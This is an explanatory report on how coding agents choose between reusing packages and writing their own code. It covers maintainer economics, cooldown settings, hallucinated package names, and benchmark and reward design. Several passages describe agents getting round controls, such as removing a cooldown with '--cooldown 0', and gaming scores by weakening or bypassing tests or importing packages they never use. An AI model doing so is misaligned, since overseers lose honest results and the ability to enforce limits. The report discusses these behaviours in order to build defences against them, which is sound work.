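Feature flags are a good test case because Claude Code usually builds them itself. Suppose a small team wants to show a new page to its own staff before customers see it. The team can do this with one table in its existing database and a short function. A mistake would show the page to the wrong people, but the team could correct it in minutes, so building is sensible. If the team also wants controlled experiments and a record of who changed each flag, it has much more to build and check, and a paid service may cost less.

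Payments are different, because a failure can lose customers' money and the provider also handles legal duties. The agent should recommend a provider and let a person open the account. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) similarly predicts a strong shift towards building for common and simple custom applications, but hardly any for systems a business can't run without. Vendors also use AI to cut their costs, and can spread those costs over many customers.

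Companies don't seem to have switched from buying software to building it on a large scale. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build the same thing itself. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 18.6% of developers who build in-house software said they were replacing a paid vendor. Neither survey measured how much spending this replaced or whether the new tools lasted.

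US investment figures show the opposite trend. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the statistics value in-house software by what developers are paid, so they would not show an increase if the same staff built more with agents. They also end in 2025, before the strongest agents were available.

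The Craft suite shows why building software quickly isn't enough reason to write it instead of reusing it. In 12 days, its contributors and their agents published early versions of 12 applications meant to rival products such as Photoshop and Excel. By the project's own estimates, the median application was 50% ready for real work. A company that adopted one would have to build the missing parts itself or wait for the project to add them.

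### What happens to the people who maintain libraries

An agent's choice between reusing a library and writing its own code may affect the library's maintainers as well as the project it is working on. Maintainers often rely on users for income, bug reports and recognition.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how AI agents affect open-source software. In the model, each user picks a package and uses it either directly or through an agent. Agents make software cheaper to build, which encourages developers to start more projects. But maintainers earn money only from people who use the project directly, for example those who read its documentation and find a paid product there. If a share v of users uses agents, income per user falls to 1 − v times its previous level.

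With v at 70%, maintainers keep 30% of their income per user. With the values Koren and colleagues chose, developers would start as many projects as before only if income per user stayed above (1 − v)^0.1 of its old level. Here that threshold is 0.3^0.1, or about 89%, so cheaper development would make up for a drop of only about 11%, far less than the 70% they would lose.

The agents in this model still import packages. The harm comes from people no longer visiting the project, so an agent that always preferred packages wouldn't prevent it. If agents wrote their own code instead, maintainers would lose that usage too.

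Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling websites, fits the pattern. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen nearly 80%, although downloads kept rising. Tailwind depended unusually heavily on people reading its documentation, so other projects may lose much less. The 70% is also an assumption, and one of the model's other values comes from research on video games. In a version of Koren and colleagues' model where only developers use AI and users still deal with projects directly, more projects start and the average quality of published projects rises.

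Malo and colleagues found that downloads grew faster on both npm and PyPI after February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Download counts therefore don't suggest that people are using libraries less in general. But automated systems make many downloads, so the counts don't show how many people or projects chose a package. Small utilities could be losing new users while existing software keeps downloading them.

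Fault reports haven't stopped either. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found that AI increasingly discovers bugs by reading source code. Reports that involved AI were more complete but not necessarily more often valid. Many maintainers now receive too many reports. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), contributions rose after 2025 while their quality fell, and the cURL project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of valid submissions fell to about 5%.

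Even many reports can't fully replace what maintainers learn from use. When a project regenerates a function and later finds a fault in it, the fix usually stays in that project. Singla and Davis point out that a popular package collects documentation, tests and clarified edge cases over the years, and that these make it possible to regenerate the package. If fewer people improve the shared version, later agents will have less to work from.

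A download alone pays the maintainer nothing, so none of this is a good reason to install a package that a project doesn't need. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with the packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. They calculate that if 70% of use went through agents and there were no other income, each of those users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Grants and company contracts could provide the money instead, but they would have to supply at least 84% of income if agent use paid nothing.

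When a coding agent finds a fault in a package, it can help by writing a short test that reproduces the fault and drafting a report for the developer to check and send. Reports that agents send unchecked would only add to the maintainers' backlog.

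## Can instructions and installation controls steer the choice?

A team can write a rule about packages into its agent's instructions or configure its tools to enforce the rule. For example, to avoid releases less than seven days old, the team can write "don't install versions released in the past seven days" in a context file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which gives an agent standing instructions for a repository. This works only if the agent looks up release dates and follows the instruction. The team can also set `min-release-age=7` in npm's settings file, which makes npm skip newer versions whether or not the agent has read any instructions.

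A setting limits an agent only if the agent can't change it. In pipx, a tool that installs Python programs, a waiting period given on the command line overrides every other setting (*Dependency cooldown*), so an agent could remove the wait by typing `--cooldown 0`. An agent that can edit `package.json` can usually edit npm's settings file too. One way to enforce a limit is to set it on a company's own registry server, where the agent can't change it, and block network access to all other registries.

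### Lulla and Zhang's experiment

The three main ways to persuade an agent are context files, skills and package-search tools. The agent reads a context file before every task, but it loads a skill only when it judges that the skill applies, so it may never open one. A package-search tool lets the agent look for packages that do a certain job, but gives no advice.

There is some evidence that instructions affect code reuse and imports. Ma and colleagues more than doubled the reuse of earlier functions by providing a list of them, and Twist and colleagues reduced imports by telling models to prefer the standard library. Neither study tested whether a context file changes an agent's choice between a package and its own code.

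Lulla and Zhang have designed an experiment to test whether instructions and installation controls affect an agent's choice between installing a package and writing its own code. Claude Code and Codex will work on five projects: a web server, a file-sharing client, a command shell, a data store and a message broker. Each project has five stages and comes in Python and JavaScript versions. Every stage includes at least one job that a well-known package could do. The web server, for example, has to parse incoming requests, so the agent can install a parser such as h11 or write one. The task descriptions don't name a library or hint at either choice.

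The main hypothesis is that context files affect this choice. It has three conditions:

- no context file
- a context file that says "prefer reusing existing libraries over custom implementations"
- a context file that says "prefer custom implementations over external libraries"

The researchers will record whether the agent imports an external library at each decision point. Each of the three conditions needs 100 sessions, one for every combination of two agents, five projects, five stages and two languages, for a total of 300. Every session starts from the same prepared code, with no packages from earlier sessions. To see how much chance affects the results, the researchers will first run one project five times without a context file. If fewer than 80% of the combinations have the same result all five times, they will run the full experiment three times.

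The other eight hypotheses cover these questions:

| Question | What Lulla and Zhang expect |
|---|---|
| Does a context file work better than a skill with the same instructions? | Yes |
| Does a package-search tool change how often agents use packages? | Yes, they use more |
| Do agents stop to ask about a library when they can't skip approval? | Yes, more often |
| Do agents obey "do not implement this yourself" more than "prefer a library"? | Yes |
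| Do agents told to use a library keep choosing the same ones? | Yes |
| Does a list of approved or prohibited packages change the choice? | Yes |
| Do agents leave out new libraries even when told to list them all? | Yes |
| Do they list libraries that don't exist or that the code doesn't use? | Yes |

This is a plan and reports no findings. Its design also limits what any results could show. Lulla and Zhang count the standard library as custom code, so an agent that follows the advice to reuse libraries and chooses a built-in module will seem to have ignored it. The projects were inspired by tutorials in which people build such programs themselves, and a model trained on those tutorials may write more of its own code than it would in ordinary work. Most importantly, the main test measures whether agents follow the instruction, not whether they chose well.

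### Getting an accurate list of new packages

Lulla and Zhang will score the agent's report of its new libraries in two ways:

- Coverage = libraries the agent both used and named ÷ libraries it used
- Precision = libraries it named correctly ÷ libraries it named

Suppose a login system uses passlib, python-jose and requests, but the agent lists passlib, requests and bcrypt. Coverage is two thirds because the agent leaves out python-jose. Precision is also two thirds because the code doesn't use bcrypt, even though bcrypt is a real package.

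The hypothesis about wrong names counts as confirmed if even one session with the disclosure instruction contains a wrong name. A positive result would therefore be weak evidence of how often this happens, so the average precision will be more useful.

A team can identify every new package without relying on the agent's report by comparing the lockfile before and after the task. This includes transitive packages, which coverage leaves out. In a Python project without a lockfile, the team can compare the output of `pip freeze`, which lists the installed packages. The agent still has to explain why it added each package, because neither comparison shows that.

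### Approved lists and install approval

The approved and prohibited lists in Lulla and Zhang's experiment are text in a context file, so the agent can ignore them. Both lists will contain the five most downloaded packages for each job. Models already tend to choose popular packages, so an agent may appear to obey the approved list without being influenced by it. The prohibited list is a better test because following it means avoiding the packages the agent would usually choose.

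A company can enforce a list of approved packages by running a registry that carries only those packages and blocking access to other registries. But an agent that can't install a package may write the code itself, even for a job such as cryptography where an established package would be safer. A strict list therefore needs a quick way to request additions.

npm 12 enforces a different kind of list. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), since July it has blocked install scripts, which are commands that a package runs during installation, unless the project allows them. It also blocks packages that come from a git repository or a web address instead of the registry. This stops some malicious code from running immediately, but an agent usually runs the program or its tests soon after installing a package, and the package's own code can run then.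 The approvals are stored in `package.json`, so a person should review any change to them.

A harness can also ask a person before each install. TrendAI recommends this for new or unfamiliar packages, along with installing them in a disposable container. If the harness asks only about packages that aren't yet in the lockfile, people will have fewer requests to read.

The harness can run an automatic check before packages are installed, but a check that only looks for `npm install` in a command will miss a script that installs packages. Checking what would be installed is more reliable. With npm's `package-lock-only` option, the harness can update the lockfile without installing anything, examine every new entry, and then allow or refuse the installation.

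### Why a package's existence proves little

A package that exists in the registry may still be the wrong one, because its name may have been registered by an attacker or belong to an unrelated project. For example, the Python package tabula-py reads tables from PDF files, and programs load it with `import tabula`. An agent that runs `pip install tabula` will successfully install a different project.

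*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) proposes a two-layer detector for models that people run on their own computers. The first layer looks up each package name on PyPI. If the name isn't there, the detector checks a list of 24 packages whose import and install names differ, such as `cv2` and `opencv-python`. The second layer runs a classifier on names that do exist, using ten features that include the name's similarity to popular packages, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. If the detector flags a name, the model tries again, and if that fails, a larger model takes over.

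Raj and Sahu tested a detector for invented package names in August 2026, using two Llama models and 300 prompts, 105 of which were designed to provoke such names. The smaller model produced code with no flagged names on the first try for 186 prompts and on the second for another 28. The larger model did so for 14 more, bringing the total to 228 (76%). These counts rely on the detector's flags, so they don't show how many of the packages were right or whether the code worked.

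The detector flagged 179 names, and 90 of them existed on PyPI. Many of those 90 flags were probably false alarms, because 54 were for the correct import names of real packages. Of these, 36 were for `pil` (`import PIL` loads Pillow, a popular image library), and the other 18 were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Some of the 54 may still have come from wrong install commands. Raj and Sahu include all 90 when they conclude that about half of the names the models invented already belong to squatters or poor imitations of well-known packages.

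The detector makes this mistake because it consults its list of known names only when PyPI has no package with the name in the code. Raj and Sahu had a good reason for choosing this order. If an attacker registered `cv2`, a detector that always trusted that name would let the attacker's package through. It would be better to treat imports and install commands differently. For `import PIL`, the detector should confirm that the project installs Pillow, and for `pip install pil`, it should check the `pil` package.

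False alarms also explain most of the improvement that Raj and Sahu report. The smaller model used up its attempts on 79% of prompts at first and 28.7% later, but the first version of the detector had mistaken abbreviations such as `np` and ordinary English words for packages. The prompts also changed between versions.

A simple rule based on the number of maintainers and the GitHub link did as well as the full classifier, although each model's test set had at most 12 invented names. The rule would be easy to add to a harness, but an attacker could easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu didn't test this. Starting from the official documentation of the project the agent wants and using its install name is safer, although the abandoned names in `llms.txt` files show that documentation can be wrong too.

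### Agents with live registry checks

To compare ordinary models with coding agents, TrendAI first gave the models 100 web development tasks. It then took the ten tasks on which the models had invented the most package names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Cursor had three extra tools that checked package names against live registries as it worked.

Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many package names as the ordinary models, and Cursor invented the fewest. One of the remaining errors was suggesting `serverless-python-requirements` as a Python package, although it is an npm plugin.

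The results suggest that live registry checks help, but they don't show by how much. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, and TrendAI chose the ones on which the ordinary models had done worst. Those models would probably have done better on a second try, since some of their bad results were probably due to chance. Cursor also differs from the other agents in more than its registry checks.

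### A waiting period for new releases

A registry check at installation can't reveal that someone hijacked a trusted package an hour earlier. Waiting before installing new releases helps because people usually find malicious ones quickly. The malicious versions of chalk and debug were available for about two hours in September 2025, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* says that it took about three hours to discover the malicious versions of axios. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks on software packages that William Woodruff examined lasted less than a week.

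The disadvantage is that a waiting period delays good releases too. Take a project that uses version 4.1.0 of an invented package and checks for updates every hour:

| Day | What happens | No wait | Seven-day wait | Seven-day wait, with an exception for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hijacked 4.2.0 is available for three hours | Installs it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| 10 | An advisory reveals a flaw in 4.1.0, and 4.1.1 fixes it | Installs the fix | Stays on 4.1.0 | Installs the fix |
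| 17 | The fix is seven days old | Already safe | Installs the fix | Already safe |

Without an exception to the waiting period, the project runs a version with a publicly known flaw for a week. According to npm's documentation, `npm audit fix` leaves the vulnerable version in place, warns that the waiting period blocked the fix, and ends with an error. The agent should request an exception for that package rather than switch off the waiting period.

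The exception to the wait lets new releases in immediately, including bad ones. If it covers the whole package and an attacker hijacks that package on day 12, the project will install the malicious version at once. Elixir's package manager, Hex, automatically lifts the wait for any package whose installed version has an advisory. This is convenient, but an attacker could look for popular packages with an open advisory, because projects using them would accept a new release without waiting.

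An exception for exactly version 4.1.1 is much safer, because it doesn't cover later releases. The agent can get the version number from the advisory. However, 4.1.1 could itself be malicious or faulty.

*dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues against waiting periods altogether. Its example is a Python project whose update tool ignores recent releases while its security scanner requires the latest fix, so the automated checks keep failing. Exempting that exact version from the waiting period solves this. The post also says that lockfiles already provide the same protection, but they don't for a newly added package.

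A week is short compared with how long many projects take to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, among Java projects on Maven, the median delay was 110.6 days for those with no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, and 10.4 days for those that had configured it to propose new versions. Dependabot may not explain the whole difference, because careful teams may be more likely to configure it. If a project already installs fixes on the first day, a seven-day wait without exceptions would leave it exposed to known vulnerabilities for longer.

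Waiting to install new releases doesn't help against a backdoor that stays hidden for months, and it works only if somebody examines the releases in the meantime. If attacks were discovered only when victims noticed something wrong, making everyone wait would just postpone discovery. This is probably only a partial problem, because automated scanners and security researchers also examine new packages.

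### What the tools support

By late 2026, the main JavaScript and Python installers all had a waiting-period setting:

| Tool | Setting for seven days | Default | How to let a fix through |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | No wait | Exempt the package by name |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` (minutes) | One day | Exempt the package or an exact version |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` | No wait | Run that install without the option |
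| uv | `--exclude-newer "7 days"` | No wait | Set a different limit for the package |

npm added its setting in February 2026, and pip has accepted a number of days since version 26.1. Poetry, another Python tool, has had a similar setting since version 2.4.0. Because npm exempts packages only by name, someone should remove the exemption after installing the fix.

pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, if no version in the requested range is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. If an attacker registered an invented name this morning, every version of that package is new, so the default wait wouldn't stop an agent from installing it. pnpm refuses such packages if the team sets the waiting period explicitly, even to the same one day. npm also stops with an error if its setting is on and no version is old enough.

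Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing an update to it. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that security updates still arrive immediately. The delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. When an agent runs `npm install`, npm's own settings apply, so a team needs to set the waiting period there as well.

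Few projects had chosen a waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a waiting period in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, or 9%. Seven days was the most common choice, but the study didn't test which period works best. One more repository wrote `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so its waiting period had no effect. A team can catch such a mistake by trying to install a package version released that day and checking that the tool blocks it.

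## How can the choice be evaluated?

A team that changes its agent's instructions or installation settings needs to know whether the agent now chooses better. Most public benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) don't measure this. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), public benchmarks for coding agents report the share of tasks that pass the prescribed tests. For example, SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives an agent a real bug report from a GitHub project and runs tests on the repaired code.

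Tests usually check only what a program returns. An agent that has to read a date might call the project's own function, write a second copy of it, or install a package nobody needs. All three pass if they return the right date. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* cites studies in which patches that passed SWE-bench failed the developers' wider set of tests. Wider tests can catch more faulty patches, but a needless package that works correctly would still pass them. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that duplicated code built up while pass rates barely changed.

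Before a program can score an agent's choice, somebody has to decide what the agent should have done in that repository. The program can easily detect a new line in a manifest, but that doesn't show whether adding the package was a good idea.

### The design of DepDec-Bench

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues proposed DepDec-Bench, a benchmark for these decisions, after finding that agents chose dependency versions with known vulnerabilities more often than people did. Each task gives the agent a repository as it stood at one point in its history, a request and sometimes the output of failing tests. The agent returns a patch, which may change both source code and manifests. A scoring program installs the dependencies, runs the tests and calculates five measures.

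The tasks come in four families:

| Family | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse available | The project already has a suitable dependency | Use it, without adding a package or rewriting its functions |
| Addition justified | The task needs something the repository lacks | Add an approved package in an approved version |
| Addition unnecessary | A new package would work but isn't warranted | Use the standard library or the project's own code |
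| Safe version | The task requires a change of version | Choose one with no known flaw that the policy allows |

Evaluators can run each task twice, once with the dependency policy in the prompt (such as "no new dependencies") and once without it, and score both runs by the same policy. This tests both whether an agent follows stated rules and whether it makes good decisions without them. If the agent does well only when it can read the policy, adding the policy to a context file should help. If it breaks rules it has read, the team needs settings that enforce them.

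The track without a stated policy is fair for known flaws, because any agent with network access can look up advisories. It is less fair for approved packages, because an agent can't work out which ones a company has approved, and a low score would partly reflect bad guesses.

These are the five measures:

- Reuse score: does the patch use a suitable dependency that the project already has? The agent gets credit only if there is evidence from the test run, such as a record of loaded modules.
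- Unnecessary-add penalty: does the patch add a package when an existing dependency or the standard library would do?
- Constraint compliance: do added and updated packages follow the approved and prohibited lists?
- Vulnerability compliance: were the added and updated versions free of publicly known flaws on the task's reference date?
- Remediation disruption: if the agent chose a bad version, is the smallest upgrade to an acceptable one a bug-fix, minor or major release?

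DepDec-Bench is still a proposal. Singla's May 2026 thesis lists building such a benchmark as future work, and there is no public sign that any tasks or results have been released since. So no agent has a score on it, and nobody has tested the design on real submissions.

### A matched pair of date-parsing tasks

Singla and colleagues plan to include pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the repository has a particular dependency. The following pair is invented but uses their measures.

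Two Python 3.12 repositories each need code to read dates from a supplier. Most dates are complete, such as `2011-11-04`, but some give only a year and month, such as `2011-11`, which Python's `fromisoformat` rejects. One repository already has dateutil as a direct dependency and the other doesn't, but the request and tests are the same for both. The policy approves dateutil, as well as version 2.0.0 and later of an invented package called datekit.

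Three patches pass all the tests:

- The dateutil patch calls `dateutil.parser.isoparse`. In the repository without dateutil, it also adds the latest version to the manifest.
- The datekit patch adds datekit 1.4.0, which has a publicly known flaw that version 2.0.0 fixes.
- The local patch adds this function:

```python
def parse_supplier_date(text):
    if len(text) == 7:        # year and month only
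        text += "-01"
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text)
```

| Measure | dateutil patch | datekit patch | Local patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse score, dateutil installed | Credit | No credit | No credit |
| Reuse score, dateutil absent | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Unnecessary-add penalty, dateutil installed | No | Yes | No |
| Unnecessary-add penalty, dateutil absent | Yes | Yes | No |
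| Constraint compliance | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vulnerability compliance | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Remediation disruption | None | Major upgrade | None |

If dateutil is already installed, the dateutil patch scores best, but it beats the local patch only on the reuse score. If dateutil is not installed, the local patch scores best because its few lines of code avoid adding dateutil and its dependency, six. Singla and colleagues give no weights for combining the measures, so the table has no total.

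Scoring the tasks in pairs reveals habits that scoring them separately would hide. An agent that always calls dateutil gets half of the tasks right but none of the pairs. An agent that picks at random between the dateutil and local patches also gets half of the tasks right, but it gets a quarter of the pairs right.

Agents don't give the same answer every time, so each task needs several runs. Suppose an agent calls dateutil in nine of ten runs when the package is installed and in two of ten when it is absent. The difference of 70 percentage points measures how strongly the package's presence affects the agent's choice. The difference is zero for an agent that always calls dateutil or never does.

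A simple rule, "use an installed package if there is one, otherwise the standard library", also gets this pair right. Singla and colleagues intend to run rules like this as baselines, which would show how much of a model's score requires judgement. A harder version of the task could include dateutil in the lockfile only as a transitive dependency. An agent that called it without declaring it would follow the rule and pass the tests, but the project could later lose the package. Singla and colleagues suggest presence in the lockfile as one definition of "available", which could reward this mistake.

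Matched repositories are also harder to make than they look. If other code in the project calls dateutil, removing the package breaks it, and repairing that code makes the two repositories differ in more than the dependency. If nothing else calls dateutil, the agent finds an unused dependency, which a careful developer might want to delete.

The wording of the request also matters, because "add a date parser" already suggests a new package. Lulla and colleagues have a useful procedure for their experiment. One researcher drafts each task, and colleagues who didn't write it look for any mention of a library or hint at the preferred choice. They revise the text until two rounds in a row produce no objections. They then try the task on both agents and keep it only if their rules can classify the results without a person interpreting them.

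### Choices that experts disagree about

Some developers would defend the local patch even when dateutil is installed, because it makes the project less reliant on a package they may want to remove. Singla and colleagues accept that some tasks won't have one correct solution and plan to include tasks with different degrees of subjectivity.

One remedy is to have several experienced developers independently judge the possible patches before any agent attempts the task. If five developers all accept the dateutil patch and reject the datekit patch, the benchmark can score that choice. If they split three to two over the local patch, it is better to report how often agents choose it than to score it as right or wrong.

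The benchmark should also publish how much the experts disagreed. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept half of 100 patches, they will agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Update from Hell* shows why it is useful to measure agreement. Two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted 1,262 failed upgrade attempts by cause, and a third model settled their disagreements. The first two models had a kappa of 0.52, so the counts for each cause are only approximate. This kappa measures agreement between models, which may make the same mistakes, so it is no substitute for agreement between developers.

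Pull requests from real projects show which package a developer added but rarely which others they considered or why they rejected them. Singla and colleagues point out that their data doesn't show whether an added package was necessary. A benchmark that treats the developer's choice as the right answer will count that developer's mistakes as correct. Singla and colleagues therefore want to combine tasks from real changes with tasks constructed to have a clear answer. Constructed tasks are easier to score but leave out much of what makes the choice hard, such as a maintainer's preferences or an old promise to a customer.

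### Fixing the date

A dependency version with no known flaw in March may have one by September. If one agent is tested in March and another in September, and both choose the same version for the same task, they should get the same score. To keep scores consistent, DepDec-Bench would give each task a reference date and a saved copy of the advisories known then.

The package registry also has to exclude releases published after that date. Otherwise, an agent tested later could install a release newer than the saved advisories, and the scoring program would pass it without any information about it. A tester can prevent this by using a copy of the registry that contains only releases published by the reference date.

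The newest version of a package isn't necessarily the best choice. Sharma and colleagues judged staleness against the latest releases available on October 2, 2026. In one run, DeepSeek kept version 9.7.0 of a MySQL package "for predictability" after finding that the package had just moved to 26.7.0 under a new numbering scheme. That may have been a poor choice, but the same measure would also label an agent's choice stale if the agent was waiting seven days before adopting a new release. A benchmark for good choices needs to check for known flaws and compatibility as well as recency.

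A year after the reference date, the testers could also check the saved patches against new advisories to see which packages developed problems. They should report this result separately, because an agent can make a sensible choice and still be unlucky.

### Follow-up tasks that reveal later costs

The main costs of a dependency or a local function often come months after the agent adds it. A benchmark can bring them forward by continuing the task. In the repository without dateutil, three later events would affect the three patches differently:

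| Later event | dateutil patch | datekit patch | Local patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier starts sending week dates such as `2011W01` | No change needed | No change if datekit reads them | Needs a repair, because these dates also have seven characters |
| An advisory reveals a flaw in dateutil | Upgrade dateutil | No change needed | No change needed |
| datekit 2.0.0 renames its parsing function | No change needed | Upgrade datekit and edit every call | No change needed |

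The choice of follow-ups largely determines which patch wins. Packages will look better if every follow-up adds a new date format, and local code will look better if every one involves a bad release. To avoid this bias, the benchmark could take its follow-ups from the histories of real projects and weight them by how often they happen.

If each agent maintains its own patch, a strong agent may choose badly and still score well because it is good at repairs. Testers can separate the quality of the choice from skill at repairs by having one fixed agent do the later work on every patch, then comparing the tests it passes, its running cost and the number of places it has to change. A second set of results, with each agent maintaining its own code, would show how the whole system performs.

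A follow-up could test the upkeep that Singla and Davis recommend for code that has replaced a package. The agent would see security fixes from the original package and decide whether the local code needs each one. Some of the fixes should be irrelevant, so that an agent can't succeed by copying them all.

### Upgrades that break a project

Two existing kinds of maintenance test could supply parts of such a benchmark. *Update from Hell* introduces DepBench, which has 203 tasks from real pull requests where an automatic service had proposed a dependency upgrade and a person then had to repair the project's code. In one example, the project's call to `glob.sync` no longer worked with version 10 of the JavaScript package glob, so the developer changed it to `globSync`.

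To make sure that the upgrade really caused the problem, the researchers ran each project in four states:

| Upgrade | Developer's repair | New tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pass |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The last row rules out tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything. The agent never sees the developer's repair or the new tests.

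The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, and 65 tasks were not solved by any of the ten combinations. The researchers deliberately looked for upgrades that needed a person's help, so these results don't show how often agents fail at upgrades in general. The most common failure, in 36.5% of unsuccessful attempts, was updating only some of the affected code. How widely a project's code calls a package therefore affects how much work the package may require later, and a follow-up task could measure this.

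DepBench measures how well agents deal with dependencies that people have already chosen, not how well agents choose them. Its hidden tests also can't reveal every later problem. *Update from Hell* cites a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated upgrade passed the existing safety checks and then failed for users.

### SWE-Chain and an agent's own earlier code

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on upgrades that build on their own earlier work. An agent starts with an old release of a Python package, such as Flask 2.0.0, and a description of what the next release should do. After it changes the code, a new session starts from the result with the description of the following release. The benchmark has 12 such chains from nine packages, with 155 upgrades and 1,660 requirements. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions from release notes and the actual code changes.

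The researchers use two main scores. Resolving is the share of tests for the new behaviour that the agent's code passes. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that passed before:

precision = new tests passed ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken)

If an upgrade has ten new tests and the agent passes six but breaks two old tests, its resolving score is 60% and its precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

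The nine combinations of model and harness averaged 44.8% for resolving and 65.4% for precision. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the highest scores, 60.8% and 80.6%. These scores were measured after one chance to repair errors that stopped the code from running properly. The tests ran in April and May 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models available at the end of the year.

On one chain of pytest releases, Claude Opus 4.7's precision rose from 7.8% when the task description only stated each problem to 88.1% when it also gave expectations and constraints. Its resolving score rose much less, from 62.6% to 66.1%. An evaluation of dependency choices could be just as sensitive to what the prompt leaves out, so evaluators should publish their prompts and test more than one level of detail.

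*SWE-Chain* doesn't evaluate the choice between using a package and writing new code. Its agents maintain a package rather than a project that uses one, and they can't install packages because the researchers wanted to prevent them from copying the real release. A low score late in a chain may come from a difficult release rather than the agent's earlier code. Comparing it with a run of the same upgrade that starts from the official code would distinguish these causes. To test for later problems caused by the choice, researchers could combine the chains from *SWE-Chain* with the broken upgrades from *DepBench*, but start with a choice the agent made itself.

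### What to report besides a total

A single total can give opposite habits the same score. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks need a new package and 50 don't. An agent that always adds one and an agent that never does will both be right 50 times. A useful report would therefore include:

- needless additions and needless rewrites, as separate rates
- each measure by task family, with and without a stated policy
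- the share of matched pairs in which both choices were right
- the share of tasks with both passing tests and a good choice
- the success and cost of follow-up work
- disagreement among experts and variation between runs
- the model, harness, test date and network access

The report should also explain which runs it leaves out. Sharma and colleagues excluded 34 of 180 runs because Claude Opus 5.5 never declared the package they were looking for. That made sense for a study of version numbers, but those runs would be among the most interesting in a benchmark of reuse, because the agent may have written the code itself.

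Evaluations should report results with and without extra tools side by side. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that intercepts changes to a manifest, looks up each package and blocks any outdated version with a message naming the latest one. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it had first written a stale version. This helps the project, but the improvement comes from the tool and doesn't show that the model got better at choosing versions.

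### Raising the score without choosing better

An agent that never adds or updates a package would score perfectly on four of the five DepDec-Bench measures, because they penalise only new or changed dependencies. This would be true even if the agent wrote its own cryptography. It would do worse on the reuse score and on tasks that justify adding a package, which is another reason to publish results by family. Copying a package's source code into the repository avoids the same four penalties, so the scoring program also has to check for copied code.

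An agent could get credit for reuse by importing dateutil and then parsing the dates with its own function. A record of loaded modules would show dateutil whether or not the program parsed dates with it. Checking for a call to `isoparse` is a stronger test, but the agent could call it and ignore the result. Testers could instead make `isoparse` return a wrong date. If the program's output stays the same, the program isn't using the result.

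Some agents interfere with the tests. *Update from Hell* attributes 71 of the 1,262 failures at least partly to weakened or bypassed tests. Adding the final tests only after the agent has finished prevents the simplest form of interference.

Agents can also look up the answer, or remember it from training if the tasks are public. DepBench blocks the original project's page but lets agents download dependencies and read their documentation. SWE-Chain blocks PyPI, which would be a mistake in a test of dependency choices, because agents need the registry to check that a package exists and is still maintained. A frozen copy of the registry gives agents that information without the later releases, and unpublished tasks make memorised answers less useful.

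## How could a model be trained to choose well?

Once a program can score an agent's dependency choices, developers can also use the score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method for training coding agents, in which a patch gets the reward only if it passes every test. A passing patch therefore gets the same reward whether it reuses code or duplicates it.

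### Four attempts at one task

A common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that a task involves reading a date, and the repository already has a suitable `parse_timestamp` function:

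| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `parse_timestamp` and passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Writes a second copy of it and passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Adds a needless package, in a version with a known flaw, and passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Fails a test | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the first three attempts equally. If all four attempts passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

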